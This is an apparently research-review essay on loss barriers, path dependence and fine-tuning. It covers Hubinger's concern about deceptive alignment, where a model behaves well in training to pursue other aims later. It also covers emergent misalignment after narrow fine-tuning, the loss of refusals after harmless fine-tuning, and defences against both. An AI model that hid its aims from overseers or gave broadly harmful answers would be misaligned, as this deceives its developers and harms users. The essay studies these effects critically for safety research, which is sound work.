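Distance between the models' weights is a harder alternative explanation to rule out. Clustering the models by Euclidean distance gave equally clear groups, which also predicted HANS accuracy. Juneja and colleagues found that the relation between distance and convexity gap differs within and between clusters, so the gap doesn't simply measure distance. But they allow that distance may be the main factor in how a model generalizes, with the barriers only forcing the models apart. Computing distance doesn't require evaluating the loss, so the study doesn't show that barriers add much to it as a predictor.

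### What the clusters have in common

The method split the MNLI models into a cluster of 88 and a cluster of 12. The researchers also clustered 100 models trained on QQP, a set of paired Quora questions that models must label as duplicates or not. Its probe set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with their words rearranged, so two questions can share all their words but differ in meaning. In a third task, CoLA, models judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and the probe set draws on linguistics papers that the training data did not include.

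| Task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary validation accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS lexical overlap, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | Ordinary validation F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Ordinary validation correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | New linguistics papers, correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

(F1 is a score that penalizes both missed duplicates and false alarms. The CoLA figures are correlations between a model's labels and the correct ones.)

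In every pair in the HANS row, the right answer is "does not follow", so a wrong answer is the one that the word-overlap shortcut would give. The loophole rate is therefore about 90% in the smaller cluster and 70% in the larger one, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers call models with higher scores "generalizing", but the typical model in the larger cluster is still far from the intended solution.

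On the constituent pairs, models from the smaller cluster tend to do better instead. Juneja and colleagues infer that models in the larger cluster have learned to use grammatical structure, including shortcuts that depend on it, while those in the smaller cluster treat sentences more like unordered bags of words. If they are right, the barrier separates two groups that rely on different loopholes. A developer who found the barrier would know that the groups differ, but would still end up with a loophole by choosing either one.

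One could object that the barrier only separates well-trained models from slightly worse ones. The larger MNLI cluster leads by just half a point on ordinary accuracy, but that is 2.5 standard deviations because ordinary accuracy varies so little between seeds. Its 20-point lead on HANS is only 1.9 standard deviations. The researchers respond by comparing the best model in the smaller cluster with the larger cluster's mean. That model falls short by 1.3 standard deviations on HANS and 1.0 on ordinary accuracy. In this comparison the gap is larger on HANS, the reverse of the first, so neither comparison is very persuasive.

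The constituent result is a better counterargument. If the smaller cluster were simply worse, or more inclined to answer "follows", it should have done worse on both kinds of pair.

The objection is more serious for QQP. The clusters differ by 7 standard deviations on the ordinary score and by 2.4 on PAWS-QQP, where the difference is about one hundredth of a point of F1. Juneja and colleagues concede that PAWS-QQP may not capture what distinguishes these clusters. They also note that the ordinary scores and the convexity gaps come from the same validation examples, which could exaggerate the link between them.

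The separation is cleaner on CoLA, but it comes from one model out of 48, which accounted for all the substantial gaps. That model scored highest on sentences from the new linguistics papers, though its ordinary score was typical. Since the isolated model was the better one here, distance from the main cluster is not a sign of a loophole either.

### Early connections and later behaviour

The researchers measured the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning to check whether those in the smaller cluster just needed more training. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. If this holds elsewhere, a developer could compare runs early and predict which strategy each would end up with. The developer would need at least a few earlier runs whose behaviour on a probe set is already known, because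 clustering alone doesn't identify the strategy each cluster represents.

The starting point of fine-tuning seems to matter. Juneja and colleagues first trained the new output layer alone, with everything else frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole network. In the first stage, the loss has a single valley in the output layer's weights, so all seeds should settle in about the same place before full fine-tuning begins. Models trained this way had much smaller convexity gaps and no longer formed clear clusters. Their HANS scores shifted only slightly, but that is about what one would expect, since only 12 of the original 100 models were in the smaller cluster.

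### Planted cues

BERT's clusters arose by themselves, so the researchers had to work out afterwards what distinguished them. Lubana and colleagues instead built image datasets with a loophole they knew in advance.

Their definition of a mechanism assumes that each image comes from a list of independent attributes, such as shape and background, and that one can change any attribute while keeping the others. Write $\mathcal{D}_{i\to\alpha}$ for the dataset with attribute $i$ set to the value $\alpha$ in every image. Invariance to attribute $i$, in the sense described earlier, then means that

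$$L(\theta;\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{i\to\alpha})$$

so setting the attribute at random doesn't change the average loss.

The paper claims that changing one attribute at a time is enough, because a network that is invariant to each of two attributes separately must be invariant to changing both. This can fail when the attributes are correlated in the data. For example, suppose a network takes a majority vote among three cues, each of which determines the correct label. Randomizing one cue does no harm because the other two outvote it, but randomizing two does. The paper's proof applies the invariance to already altered images, but a test on the original dataset doesn't guarantee that it holds for them. A search for loopholes that removes one cue at a time could therefore miss a network that relies on several.

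The experiments avoid this problem because they use one planted cue per dataset. In the CIFAR-10 images, the position of a box indicates the class. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the colour of the box gives the first digit of the class number and its position gives the second. In the third dataset, Dominoes, each CIFAR-10 image is joined to a picture of clothing that matches its class.

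Lubana and colleagues trained one network on images with the cue and another on images without it. The first relied on the cue and the second ignored it. In both architectures tested, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, a curved path of low loss joined the two networks, but the straight line between them had a barrier, even after the units were aligned. As with BERT, behaviour changed along the curved path. But the two networks had seen different data, and barriers can have other causes, such as limited width, so this comparison alone can't show that the difference in cue use caused the barrier.

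The fine-tuning experiments are more informative. The researchers took networks that relied on the box cue and trained them further on images without it. After fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate (the size of each training step), there was usually no barrier between the old and new networks, and the new one still relied on the box. A large learning rate produced a barrier, and the new network ignored the box. When the box had predicted the class perfectly in the original data, even a small learning rate had both effects. In that case the network had learned nothing about the pictures themselves, so it had no useful features without the box.

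Barriers and behaviour changed together in all of these runs, but step size affects both. Larger steps take a network further from where it started, which gives it more opportunity to learn something new and also makes a barrier more likely. The BERT study has the same problem with distance.

Fine-tuning on clean data can leave a loophole in place, even if the network does well on that data. In these experiments, a linear connection between a fine-tuned model and a predecessor with a known loophole was a warning that the loophole was still there.

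### The disputed proof about curved paths

The curved paths also have theoretical support from Proposition 2 in Lubana and colleagues, which states that, with enough surplus parameters, a continuous low-loss path joins any two solutions, even if their mechanisms differ. The proof relies on *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, which shows that one extra unit per layer is enough to join isolated solutions.

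A commenter objected to this proof in the forum discussion under *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*. The earlier theorem assumes that a network of the minimum size has only one solution, apart from reordering its units, so the theorem connects only copies of that solution. It doesn't cover two networks with different mechanisms, because they aren't copies of the same solution.

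*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* includes a case, for networks with one hidden layer, in which the connected set contains every zero-loss solution. But that case requires infinitely many data points covering the whole input space, so no input would be off-distribution and all zero-loss networks would compute the same function. The result therefore can't show that solutions with different behaviour are connected.

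The proof also cites the theorem by Nguyen discussed earlier, which doesn't need a unique solution. The commenter finally concluded that this theorem does establish the claim, but only if one layer has two hidden units per training example. This matches the requirement Zhao and colleagues report for Nguyen's original result, and is far stronger than requiring one extra unit per layer.

So Proposition 2 seems to hold under much narrower conditions than its proof suggests. This doesn't undermine the experiments, because the researchers found their curved paths by search.

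The post above that discussion raises a broader doubt about inferring a model's strategy from the loss surface. In the studies it cites, small networks learning modular addition at first rely almost entirely on memorized examples, but the mechanism for real addition begins to form near the start of training and keeps growing. If larger networks behave similarly, which the post leaves open, a barrier would mostly reflect whichever mechanism currently produces the outputs and could fail to reveal a second one that is only partly formed. One commenter replied that the two connectivity studies show that models in the same basin generalize alike, and another pointed out that both studies support this only for models connected by straight lines.

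### What the conjecture claims

According to Conjecture 1, two networks must have different mechanisms if no barrier-free straight line can join them, even after allowing for symmetries. Equivalently, two networks with the same mechanism can always be lined up so that the barrier disappears. The conjecture does not imply that networks with different mechanisms must have a barrier between them.

The paper's appendix contains a proof for a simple case, a network with one hidden layer of rectifier units and fixed output weights.

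1. If the loss is zero all along the line between two solutions, then on every training input the same units must be active in both networks.
2. Features differ in complexity, which the appendix measures by how many linear pieces a network needs in order to read the label off them.
3. Networks that rely on features of different complexity activate their units with different frequencies, so no reordering makes their activity match.
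4. Therefore no barrier-free straight line can join them.

The theorem shows that certain differences in mechanism produce a barrier. The conjecture is the reverse, that a barrier implies a difference in mechanism, so the theorem doesn't prove it even in the simple case. Proving it there would require showing that two networks with the same mechanism always have matching unit activity after some reordering of the units. The rest of the proof would be easy, because when the activity matches, the outputs change linearly along the line between the networks and stay correct throughout. The appendix supports the claim about matching activity only with examples, in which networks that relied on the same feature could be joined.

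Lubana and colleagues also grant exceptions to the claim that different mechanisms produce a barrier. In a linear model, a barrier-free line connects any two solutions, whatever features they use. The first cow detector, with its line of solutions from shape to pasture, is an example. Networks with hidden layers might also be linearly connected if they rely on different features of equal complexity. The researchers think this will rarely matter in practice, because SGD tends to learn all equally simple features together. But a real loophole may be only slightly simpler than the intended behaviour, or no simpler at all, so a test that depends on unequal complexity could fail in the cases where the two are hardest to tell apart.

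### Using a barrier to remove a loophole

A correlation between barriers and mechanisms would be more convincing if creating a barrier also changed the mechanism. Lubana and colleagues tested this with a method they call connectivity-based fine-tuning.

It starts from a network $\theta_C$ that relies on the cue and a small set of clean images without it. The method then minimizes

$$L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}})+L_B+\tfrac{1}{K}L_I$$

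where $K$ is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean images. The second creates the barrier:

$$L_B=\mathbb{E}_t\,\big|\,1-L\big((1-t)\theta+t\theta_C;\ \mathcal{D}_{\text{cue}}\big)\big|$$

It picks random points near the middle of the straight line back to $\theta_C$ and pushes the loss at those points, measured on images with the cue, towards 1. The last term, $L_I$, penalizes the difference between the network's average internal responses to each class with and without the cue.

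In one experiment, 60% of the original CIFAR-10 training images carried the box, and fine-tuning used 2,500 clean images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. In the last column, the box stays but a random picture replaces the original, so accuracy there measures how often the network follows the box, which is effectively a loophole rate. A network that ignores the box should score about 10.

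| Method | No box | Box moved at random | Picture replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Retraining only the last layer | 71.6 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Last layer first, then the whole network | 70.6 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| Same, without the barrier term | 75.8 | 69.3 | 24.4 |

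After ordinary fine-tuning, the network scores well on clean images, but its predictions still follow the box most of the time. Connectivity-based fine-tuning removes nearly all of this reliance on the box and lowers accuracy on clean images by less than two points.

In the last row, which omits the barrier term, accuracy with a randomly placed box is still 69.3%, so the invariance term alone accounts for most of the improvement on this dataset. Adding the barrier term does, however, lower the loophole rate from 24% to chance level. With the barrier term but not the invariance term, accuracy is 68.8%, so either term alone is nearly sufficient for accuracy here.

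On CIFAR-100 the barrier term matters far more. At the same 60% share of cues, accuracy with a randomized cue is 36.4% with the full method and 17.5% without the barrier term. When pictures are replaced, the network follows the cue on 14.6% of images with the full method and 81.6% without the barrier term. The full method is less reliable when the cue is more common, with a loophole rate of 46% when cues are on 90% of the training images.

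On Dominoes, accuracy with a randomized cue falls from 67.5% to 41.8% when the barrier term is used without the invariance term. The researchers explain that some networks created the required barrier by becoming anti-correlated with the cue. These networks had moved away from the original loophole but still used the clothing picture, now as evidence against the class it matched.

These results are the best evidence that the link between barriers and mechanisms is more than a by-product of how far a network has moved. Training could have satisfied the barrier term by shuffling or rescaling units, which would have left the network's behaviour unchanged, but it mostly didn't. However, the method can only move a network away from a loophole that someone has already identified, and it needs clean images to define what should replace that loophole.

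### Longer pretraining and the random seed

If models separated by barriers use different strategies, then knowing when fine-tuning produces barriers should help predict when behaviour depends on the seed. Robert Kirk develops this idea in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*. Path dependence is the degree to which a trained network's behaviour depends on incidental details such as the seed or data order.

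Kirk compares BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained for much longer on more data. Fine-tuned BERT models often have barriers between them, and he reads the appendix of Juneja and colleagues as showing that RoBERTa models don't. He also points to model soups, which average the weights of several fine-tuned networks. Averaging works for RoBERTa and probably requires linear connectivity, since the average of two networks lies on the line between them. Another study he cites found that later pretraining checkpoints of RoBERTa were more likely to produce connected models, though he notes that each experiment used only one pair of models.

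His explanation is that long pretraining makes one set of features clearly the most useful for the new task, so every fine-tuning run uses it. After shorter pretraining, several sets of features may be about equally useful, and which one a run uses depends on the seed. The largest language models at the time of writing were trained on their data only once and were, in his view, far from convergence. He therefore expected fine-tuning them to be path-dependent, with runs from different seeds generalizing differently. Developers would then have to inspect each fine-tuned model, because they couldn't predict its behaviour from the training process alone. Longer pretraining would make the runs more consistent, but as Kirk points out, they might all be bad.

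The argument depends heavily on RoBERTa, but the appendix supports it less than he suggests. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among their RoBERTa models, which did considerably better on lexical overlap than BERT. But the barriers between them were about as large as those between BERT models, so RoBERTa is not an example of barriers disappearing with longer pretraining. If anything, it counts against the view that barriers reveal strategies, because these models had sizeable barriers but no clear clusters.

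The reasoning about larger models also has a gap, because passing over the data only once doesn't by itself mean that training was short. One pass over a huge dataset can involve more training than many passes over a small one. Kirk partly allows for this when he suggests that models trained on more data for their size, such as Chinchilla and LLaMA, might be more consistent than GPT-3 or PaLM.

Thaman's student project, *Effects of Pre-training and Fine-tuning Time on the Linear Connectivity*, extended the comparison to a larger model. It fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large (354 million parameters) on a tenth of the data from MNLI and QQP. During fine-tuning on MNLI, the convexity gap between two seeds fell by 0.49 for BERT and by 0.60 for both RoBERTa models. Thaman concludes that more pretraining leads to better-connected models, but notes that the remaining gaps are far from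 zero.

This is weak support for Kirk's idea. Each model had only two seeds, and the tables report how much the gap fell but not how large it was at the end. RoBERTa-large also differs from RoBERTa-base in size, which might explain any difference between them instead of the length of pretraining.

The numbers also look unreliable. Thaman introduces an "improved" convexity gap, defined as the largest convexity gap on any part of the line. But the convexity gap is already the largest barrier over all parts of the line, so the two quantities should be identical. Thaman instead reports falls of 0.49 and 0.39 for BERT on MNLI. That discrepancy is about as large as the difference between BERT and RoBERTa that the conclusion depends on.

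Thaman didn't test the models on HANS or any other diagnostic set, so even accurate gaps wouldn't have shown whether the larger models' strategies depend less on the seed. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models' predictions reconverge across seeds, which is somewhat better evidence that size reduces path dependence, but they studied pretraining from scratch and next-word predictions on ordinary text.

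## The case that what training favours matters more than what is connected

A low-loss path between two solutions shows that both exist and that one could turn into the other without the loss rising, but not that training would ever make that change. On a third view, it matters more which solution training tends to produce. That depends on how low a loss each solution achieves for the size of its weights, how well it survives small disturbances, and whether training reaches it from a typical starting point.

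The four-weight cow detector shows why a path alone does little to determine which solution training finds. The gradient is zero at every point of a zero-loss path, so plain gradient descent stops at the first point it reaches. Which point that is depends on other factors, such as the starting weights, the noise from random batches, or weight decay (a small penalty on large weights).

Suppose pasture fills most of each photograph, so that its signal is twice as strong. The input $x_2$ is now 2 or −2, while $x_1$ is still 1 or −1. The training loss becomes

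$$L=(ab+2cd-1)^2$$

The cow detector $(1,1,0,0)$ still has zero loss. The pasture detector now needs only $cd=\tfrac12$, so $(0,\,0,\,0.71,\,0.71)$ is enough. A curved zero-loss path joins the two, as before.

If all four weights start at 0.01 and training takes very small steps, $c$ and $d$ grow much faster than $a$ and $b$. When the loss reaches zero, $2cd$ is about 0.993 and $ab$ is about 0.007, so the network relies almost entirely on pasture. If $a$ and $b$ start at 0.9 instead, training ends with $ab$ above 0.999, and the network relies almost entirely on shape. Both runs have the same data, loss and connected set of solutions, but the networks give opposite answers for a cow on a beach.

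In this example, training favours pasture from a small, even start, but an uneven start can override this. How often the start matters in real networks is a question about path dependence.

### High and low path dependence

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asks how to predict which model training will produce when several would behave identically in training. His main concern is a model that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other aims later. In a simpler example, a network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and then sees the same shapes with the colours swapped. It could have learned to classify by colour or by shape, and Hubinger says it always turns out to have learned colour.

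If path dependence is high, repeated runs of the same training process can produce very different models, so predicting the outcome requires following the path that training takes. Gradient descent favours changes that improve performance quickly, so we need to know how much each step towards a solution helps and how many steps must happen in sequence. A solution whose parts are useless until all of them are in place will be hard to reach, even if the finished solution is simple.

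If path dependence is low, similar runs end in essentially the same solution, whatever happened early on. We can then ignore the path training took and compare the finished solutions, for instance by how simple they are.

Connectivity could help to explain the low case. Hubinger suggests that parameter space may have so many dimensions that training can reach essentially the whole set of minimal-loss solutions and settle on the simplest. Many low-loss paths would remove one obstacle to this. But something must also push training along them, and each run of the cow detector stayed where it first reached zero loss.

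With high path dependence, a safety test halfway through training would often still be valid for the finished model, and an early correction could last, but two laboratories with slightly different training recipes might get models that behave differently. With low path dependence, their models would be more alike, but late changes in training could remove whatever an early test had found.

As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cites BERT models that generalized differently after fine-tuning on the same data, and reinforcement learning runs that succeed or fail depending on the seed. As evidence for low path dependence, he cites small networks that memorize arithmetic examples for a long time and then reliably arrive at the exact algorithm. He also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the data.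 The two methods gave similar probabilities of finding a particular function. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both plausible, and he allowed that real training might fall between them.

Path dependence is much easier to show than to rule out. Two runs that behave differently on some input are enough to show it, but ruling it out would require runs to agree on practically every input.

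### How much training forgets its start

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured one kind of path dependence directly. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 many times, varying the overall scale of the random starting weights. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale, but average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest.

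Changing the optimizer removed most of this dependence on the starting point. With Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, the gap between the best and worst scales was 4.3 points. With SGD, a higher learning rate combined with a strong penalty on large weights reduced the gap to 0.3 points, and a standard, well-tuned recipe removed it while reaching 94.2% test accuracy.

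Training for longer did not help. The gap was essentially unchanged after 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300. Das and colleagues explain this by measuring training time for SGD as

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$. The longer run increases this quantity about 17 times, while a tenfold higher learning rate increases it 100 times. Even the higher rate still left a gap of 23.8 points with batches of 128, and a rate ten times higher again left 8.1. So the formula helps to explain why some changes matter more than others, but it doesn't say how much of the start a given run will remember.

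These results suggest that path dependence is a property of the whole training recipe, and that developers can partly control it. But the experiment varied the starting scale over a wide range, from 0.1 to 2.5, and its test images came from the same source as the training images.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that changing the initial weights or the order of the data had no effect on the models' accuracy on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, either change commonly shifted final accuracy by at least 10%, and the largest difference exceeded 90%. The results of a training recipe could therefore look independent of its starting point on an ordinary test set, even if the models it produced differed on unfamiliar kinds of input.

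### Narrow and general misalignment

Emergent misalignment, the effect described earlier for risky financial advice, offers a direct test of what training favours. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

A model can fit such data in at least two ways. If the data are bad medical advice, the narrow solution is to give bad advice about medicine and behave normally otherwise. The general solution is to give harmful answers on every subject. The data cover only medicine, so they don't directly penalize either solution.

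In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why training produces the general solution. They first had to show that a narrow one existed. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce it, so they added a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour outside the narrow domain. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how much the fine-tuned model's next-word probabilities differ from the original model's. With this penalty, the model learned the narrow behaviour without the general one.

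They then compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. Efficiency is the training loss a solution reaches for a given size (norm) of parameter change. Stability is how little the loss rises when the solution is disturbed. The general solution was both more efficient and more stable.

Efficiency and stability don't have to agree. In the cow detector with the stronger pasture signal, suppose the squared weights can sum to at most 0.8. The lowest possible loss is then 0.36 using shape alone and 0.04 using pasture alone, so pasture is more efficient. But if small random noise with variance $s^2$ is added to every weight of the two zero-loss solutions, the expected loss is about $2s^2$ for shape and $4s^2$ for pasture, so pasture is less stable. The finding that the general solution did better on both measures is therefore informative.

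When Soligo and colleagues removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a weakness of the penalty as a defence, since a little training without it brought the general behaviour back.

### What the return says about barriers

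The model's return to the general solution once the penalty was removed shows that the penalty had been keeping it at the narrow solution, which was not stable under the ordinary training loss. The path training took back to the general solution can't have included a rise in loss too high for training to cross.

A barrier, as defined here, concerns the straight line between the two solutions, and training rarely follows a straight line, so we can't yet conclude that no barrier separates them.

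Training can move from the cow detector at $(1,1,0,0)$ to the pasture detector at $(0,0,0.71,0.71)$, even though the loss rises to 0.25 at the midpoint of the straight line between them. This happens if we add a small amount of weight decay and start training close to the cow detector, with $c$ and $d$ slightly above zero. Weight decay shrinks $ab$ a little, which leaves a small error. Correcting that error through $c$ and $d$ takes less weight than correcting it through $a$ and $b$, so $c$ and $d$ grow while $a$ and $b$ shrink. Training follows a curved route all the way to the pasture detector, and the loss stays close to zero throughout.

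The return to general misalignment could therefore happen whether or not there is a barrier on the straight line between the narrow and the general model. Finding out whether there is one would require measuring the training loss at points along that line.

During the return, training went from the narrow solution to the general one, and ordinary fine-tuning gave no sign of going the other way. The barrier formula gives the same value in both directions, so a barrier measurement can't show this asymmetry. The best argument for the third view is that training can reliably leave one solution for another even when the two are well connected.

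### Changing what training favours

Kaczér and colleagues tested several ways to prevent emergent misalignment, including a KL penalty of the form

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual training loss, $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They computed the divergence on the fine-tuning examples themselves. This prevented general misalignment but also blocked the narrow behaviour, which is what one would expect, since the penalty resisted any change in how the model answered those examples. It also made an unrelated arithmetic task harder to learn.

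A penalty can therefore separate narrow from general behaviour only if someone applies it in the right place. The narrow training loss didn't contain information about how the model should behave on other subjects, so Soligo and colleagues added it to get the narrow solution.

Data can supply the same information. The method that worked best overall for Kaczér and colleagues mixed selected examples of ordinary good answers into the fine-tuning data. To choose them, the researchers computed the loss on each example for an aligned model and for several deliberately misaligned ones, and ranked the examples by

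$$\frac{\text{misaligned loss}-\text{aligned loss}}{\text{aligned loss}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops examples with an unusually low aligned loss from dominating. An example with an aligned loss of 1 and a misaligned loss of 3 scores about 2. The highest-ranked examples are those on which general misalignment is most costly, so adding them breaks the tie between the two solutions. Many of them were refusals of harmful requests, which made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers filtered these out.

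This is the same remedy as adding photographs of cows on beaches, and it works without anyone knowing whether a low-loss path connects the two solutions. But it requires knowing the unwanted behaviour well enough to build misaligned models that show it.

### The search for a better minimum

If training favours general misalignment only weakly, a different learning-rate schedule might lead to a different solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the risky financial advice with several schedules. Some lowered the learning rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others repeatedly raised and lowered it. The researchers compared pairs of runs and recorded the largest difference in alignment score where the run with lower training loss was also better aligned on other subjects.

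Most of the apparent advantage of some runs over others was probably noise from a small question set. The largest difference was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on a commonly used set of 24 questions, but it fell to about 4 points with 200 general questions and to between 1.5 and 2.1 points with 320 questions about harmful requests.

The result fits the view that training strongly favours the general solution. Soligo and colleagues found a narrow solution, yet none of the schedules led to anything like it. The researchers acknowledge that their runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce general misalignment. Telling these cases apart would require comparing the runs' parameters, for instance by measuring the loss barriers between them.

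The search also counted a run as better only if its training loss was lower than that of the less aligned run. It would therefore have excluded a run that found a narrow solution at a slightly higher loss, even if that run behaved far better on other subjects. This matters because, according to Soligo and colleagues, the narrow solution has a higher loss for its size. The study changed only the schedule, for one model and one dataset, so it provides little evidence about which solutions other changes to training might produce.

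### Is emergent misalignment robust?

The argument from efficiency and stability would be much weaker if emergent misalignment were an artefact. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust it is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again, and also ran the sequence with good and bad swapped. Throughout training, they collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and used another language model to judge them.

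Training on bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, as earlier studies had found. At first, training on just 40 or so examples of good advice seemed to reverse this, and the model seemed to stay aligned even when it was trained on bad advice again. If this result had held up, it would have suggested that training strongly favours the aligned solution.

The good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the two about the same length, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a second round of bad advice could misalign the model again.

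They also looked for a sudden change of direction in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They found one around step 200, but it didn't match the change in behaviour and didn't recur in later phases. This matters because the dispute is partly about what internal signals reveal, and a distinctive event in parameter space may have nothing to do with how the model answers.

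Rao and colleagues reproduce emergent misalignment in their own experiments and don't dispute that it is real. Their main criticism concerns how quickly and permanently models switch back and forth. It applies less directly to the return from narrow to general misalignment. In that case the penalty changed while the bad advice stayed the same, so a difference in answer length is not an obvious explanation. But their results show that what training favours can depend on superficial features of the data, so a preference measured on one dataset may not hold on another with the same lesson but longer answers.

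### Losing refusals on harmless data

The experiments so far used bad fine-tuning data. Harmless data can also change how a model behaves on dangerous requests, which is harder to explain as the model learning a broader version of what it was trained to do.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had trained further to refuse harmful requests. These models gave no unsafe answers to a standard set of such requests. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instruction examples, one version gave unsafe answers to 59.6% of the requests and another to 85.7%. Choosing examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety lowered the share of unsafe answers in most cases, but it still exceeded 52%.

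A developer gets little warning of this from the fine-tuning loss, because the 100 examples contain no harmful requests. Guo and colleagues found a warning sign in the sharpness of a different loss, computed on harmful requests paired with refusals. After fine-tuning, this sharpness rose 11.2-fold in part of the final layer, while the same measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

They argue that the damaged model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. Their evidence is that inserting the safe model's final-layer internal state into the damaged model restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. Starting the damaged model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also helped, and in one version cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%.

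Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of unsafe answers back to zero. A safe solution was therefore easy to reach from the damaged model, but harmless fine-tuning had not favoured staying near it. Tests with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions showed that the repair left other abilities mostly intact, but such tests would not reveal whether the repaired model had also begun to refuse ordinary requests.

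General ability also fell more than the paper's description of mild degradation suggests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two safety-trained Llama models lost 14 and 16 points after training on the 100 examples. The corresponding Qwen models lost only 3 to 5 points, while their rate of unsafe answers rose from zero to around 70%, so they are better evidence that safety can fail while other abilities remain mostly intact.

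### How training can drift into sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of how this happens. They measure the damage to a safety skill from a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$ as approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction of change affects the model's answers on safety prompts. Only a few directions have a large effect and most have almost none, so one might expect harmless fine-tuning to miss the sensitive ones.

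The theory explains why it may not. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short training time $t$, the parameters have moved by about

$$-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}\,H g$$

Even if $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, $Hg$ may have one. Training then avoids those directions at first but gradually curves into them. The distance moved in those directions grows as $t^2$, and the damage grows as the square of that distance, so Springer and colleagues conclude that damage grows as $t^4$. Doubling the length of a short training run would therefore multiply the damage by 16.

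The two theorems behind this law don't quite establish it as stated. The theorem about damage allows an error proportional to the cube of the total distance moved. That distance grows in proportion to $t$, so the error can grow as $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ early in training. The curved drift is plausible, but the exact rate needs a further argument.

The drift depends on the fine-tuning loss, so training can't drift in this way along a direction that has no effect on that loss, like the fifth weight in the earlier cow detector. The danger comes from directions that affect the fine-tuning loss only slightly at first but matter a great deal for safety.

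The experiments give the theory partial support. The researchers rated answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Full fine-tuning on 100 maths problems raised the average for Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.42, but for LLaMA-3.2-3B only from 1.11 to 1.38. The LLaMA model stayed at 1.10 when they trained it on maths or dialogue summaries with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. This contradicts their statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

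They also computed an overlap score, which estimates how far fine-tuning has moved the weights in the sensitive directions. For full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the datasets that damaged safety from those that did less harm, but it didn't do so reliably for LoRA. Like the sharpness measure used by Guo and colleagues, it relies on safety examples that are not in the fine-tuning data. Both measures describe the loss surface for the behaviour that the researchers wanted to protect.

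### A favoured solution may not be the intended one

Efficiency and stability describe training better than connectivity does, but they are still computed from the training loss and the size of the weights or of a disturbance. The label-swap argument therefore applies to them too, and both teams would find the same detector more efficient.

Their values also depend on choices that have nothing to do with behaviour. The weights $(10,\,0.1,\,0,\,0)$ compute the same function as $(1,1,0,0)$ but have a much larger norm, so a fair comparison needs the smallest weights that implement each solution. Stability depends on the kind of noise. If the noise is proportional to each weight instead of equal for all weights, the cow and pasture detectors are equally stable.

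In fine-tuning, the norm measures the distance from the original model, so a solution's efficiency depends on where fine-tuning starts. General misalignment may require only a small change because pretraining on human text has already taught the model what a malicious character sounds like. For a model with different earlier training, the narrow solution might require a smaller change. The solution that fine-tuning favours then depends partly on earlier training. This is a form of path dependence, even if every fine-tuning run from the same model ends in the same place.

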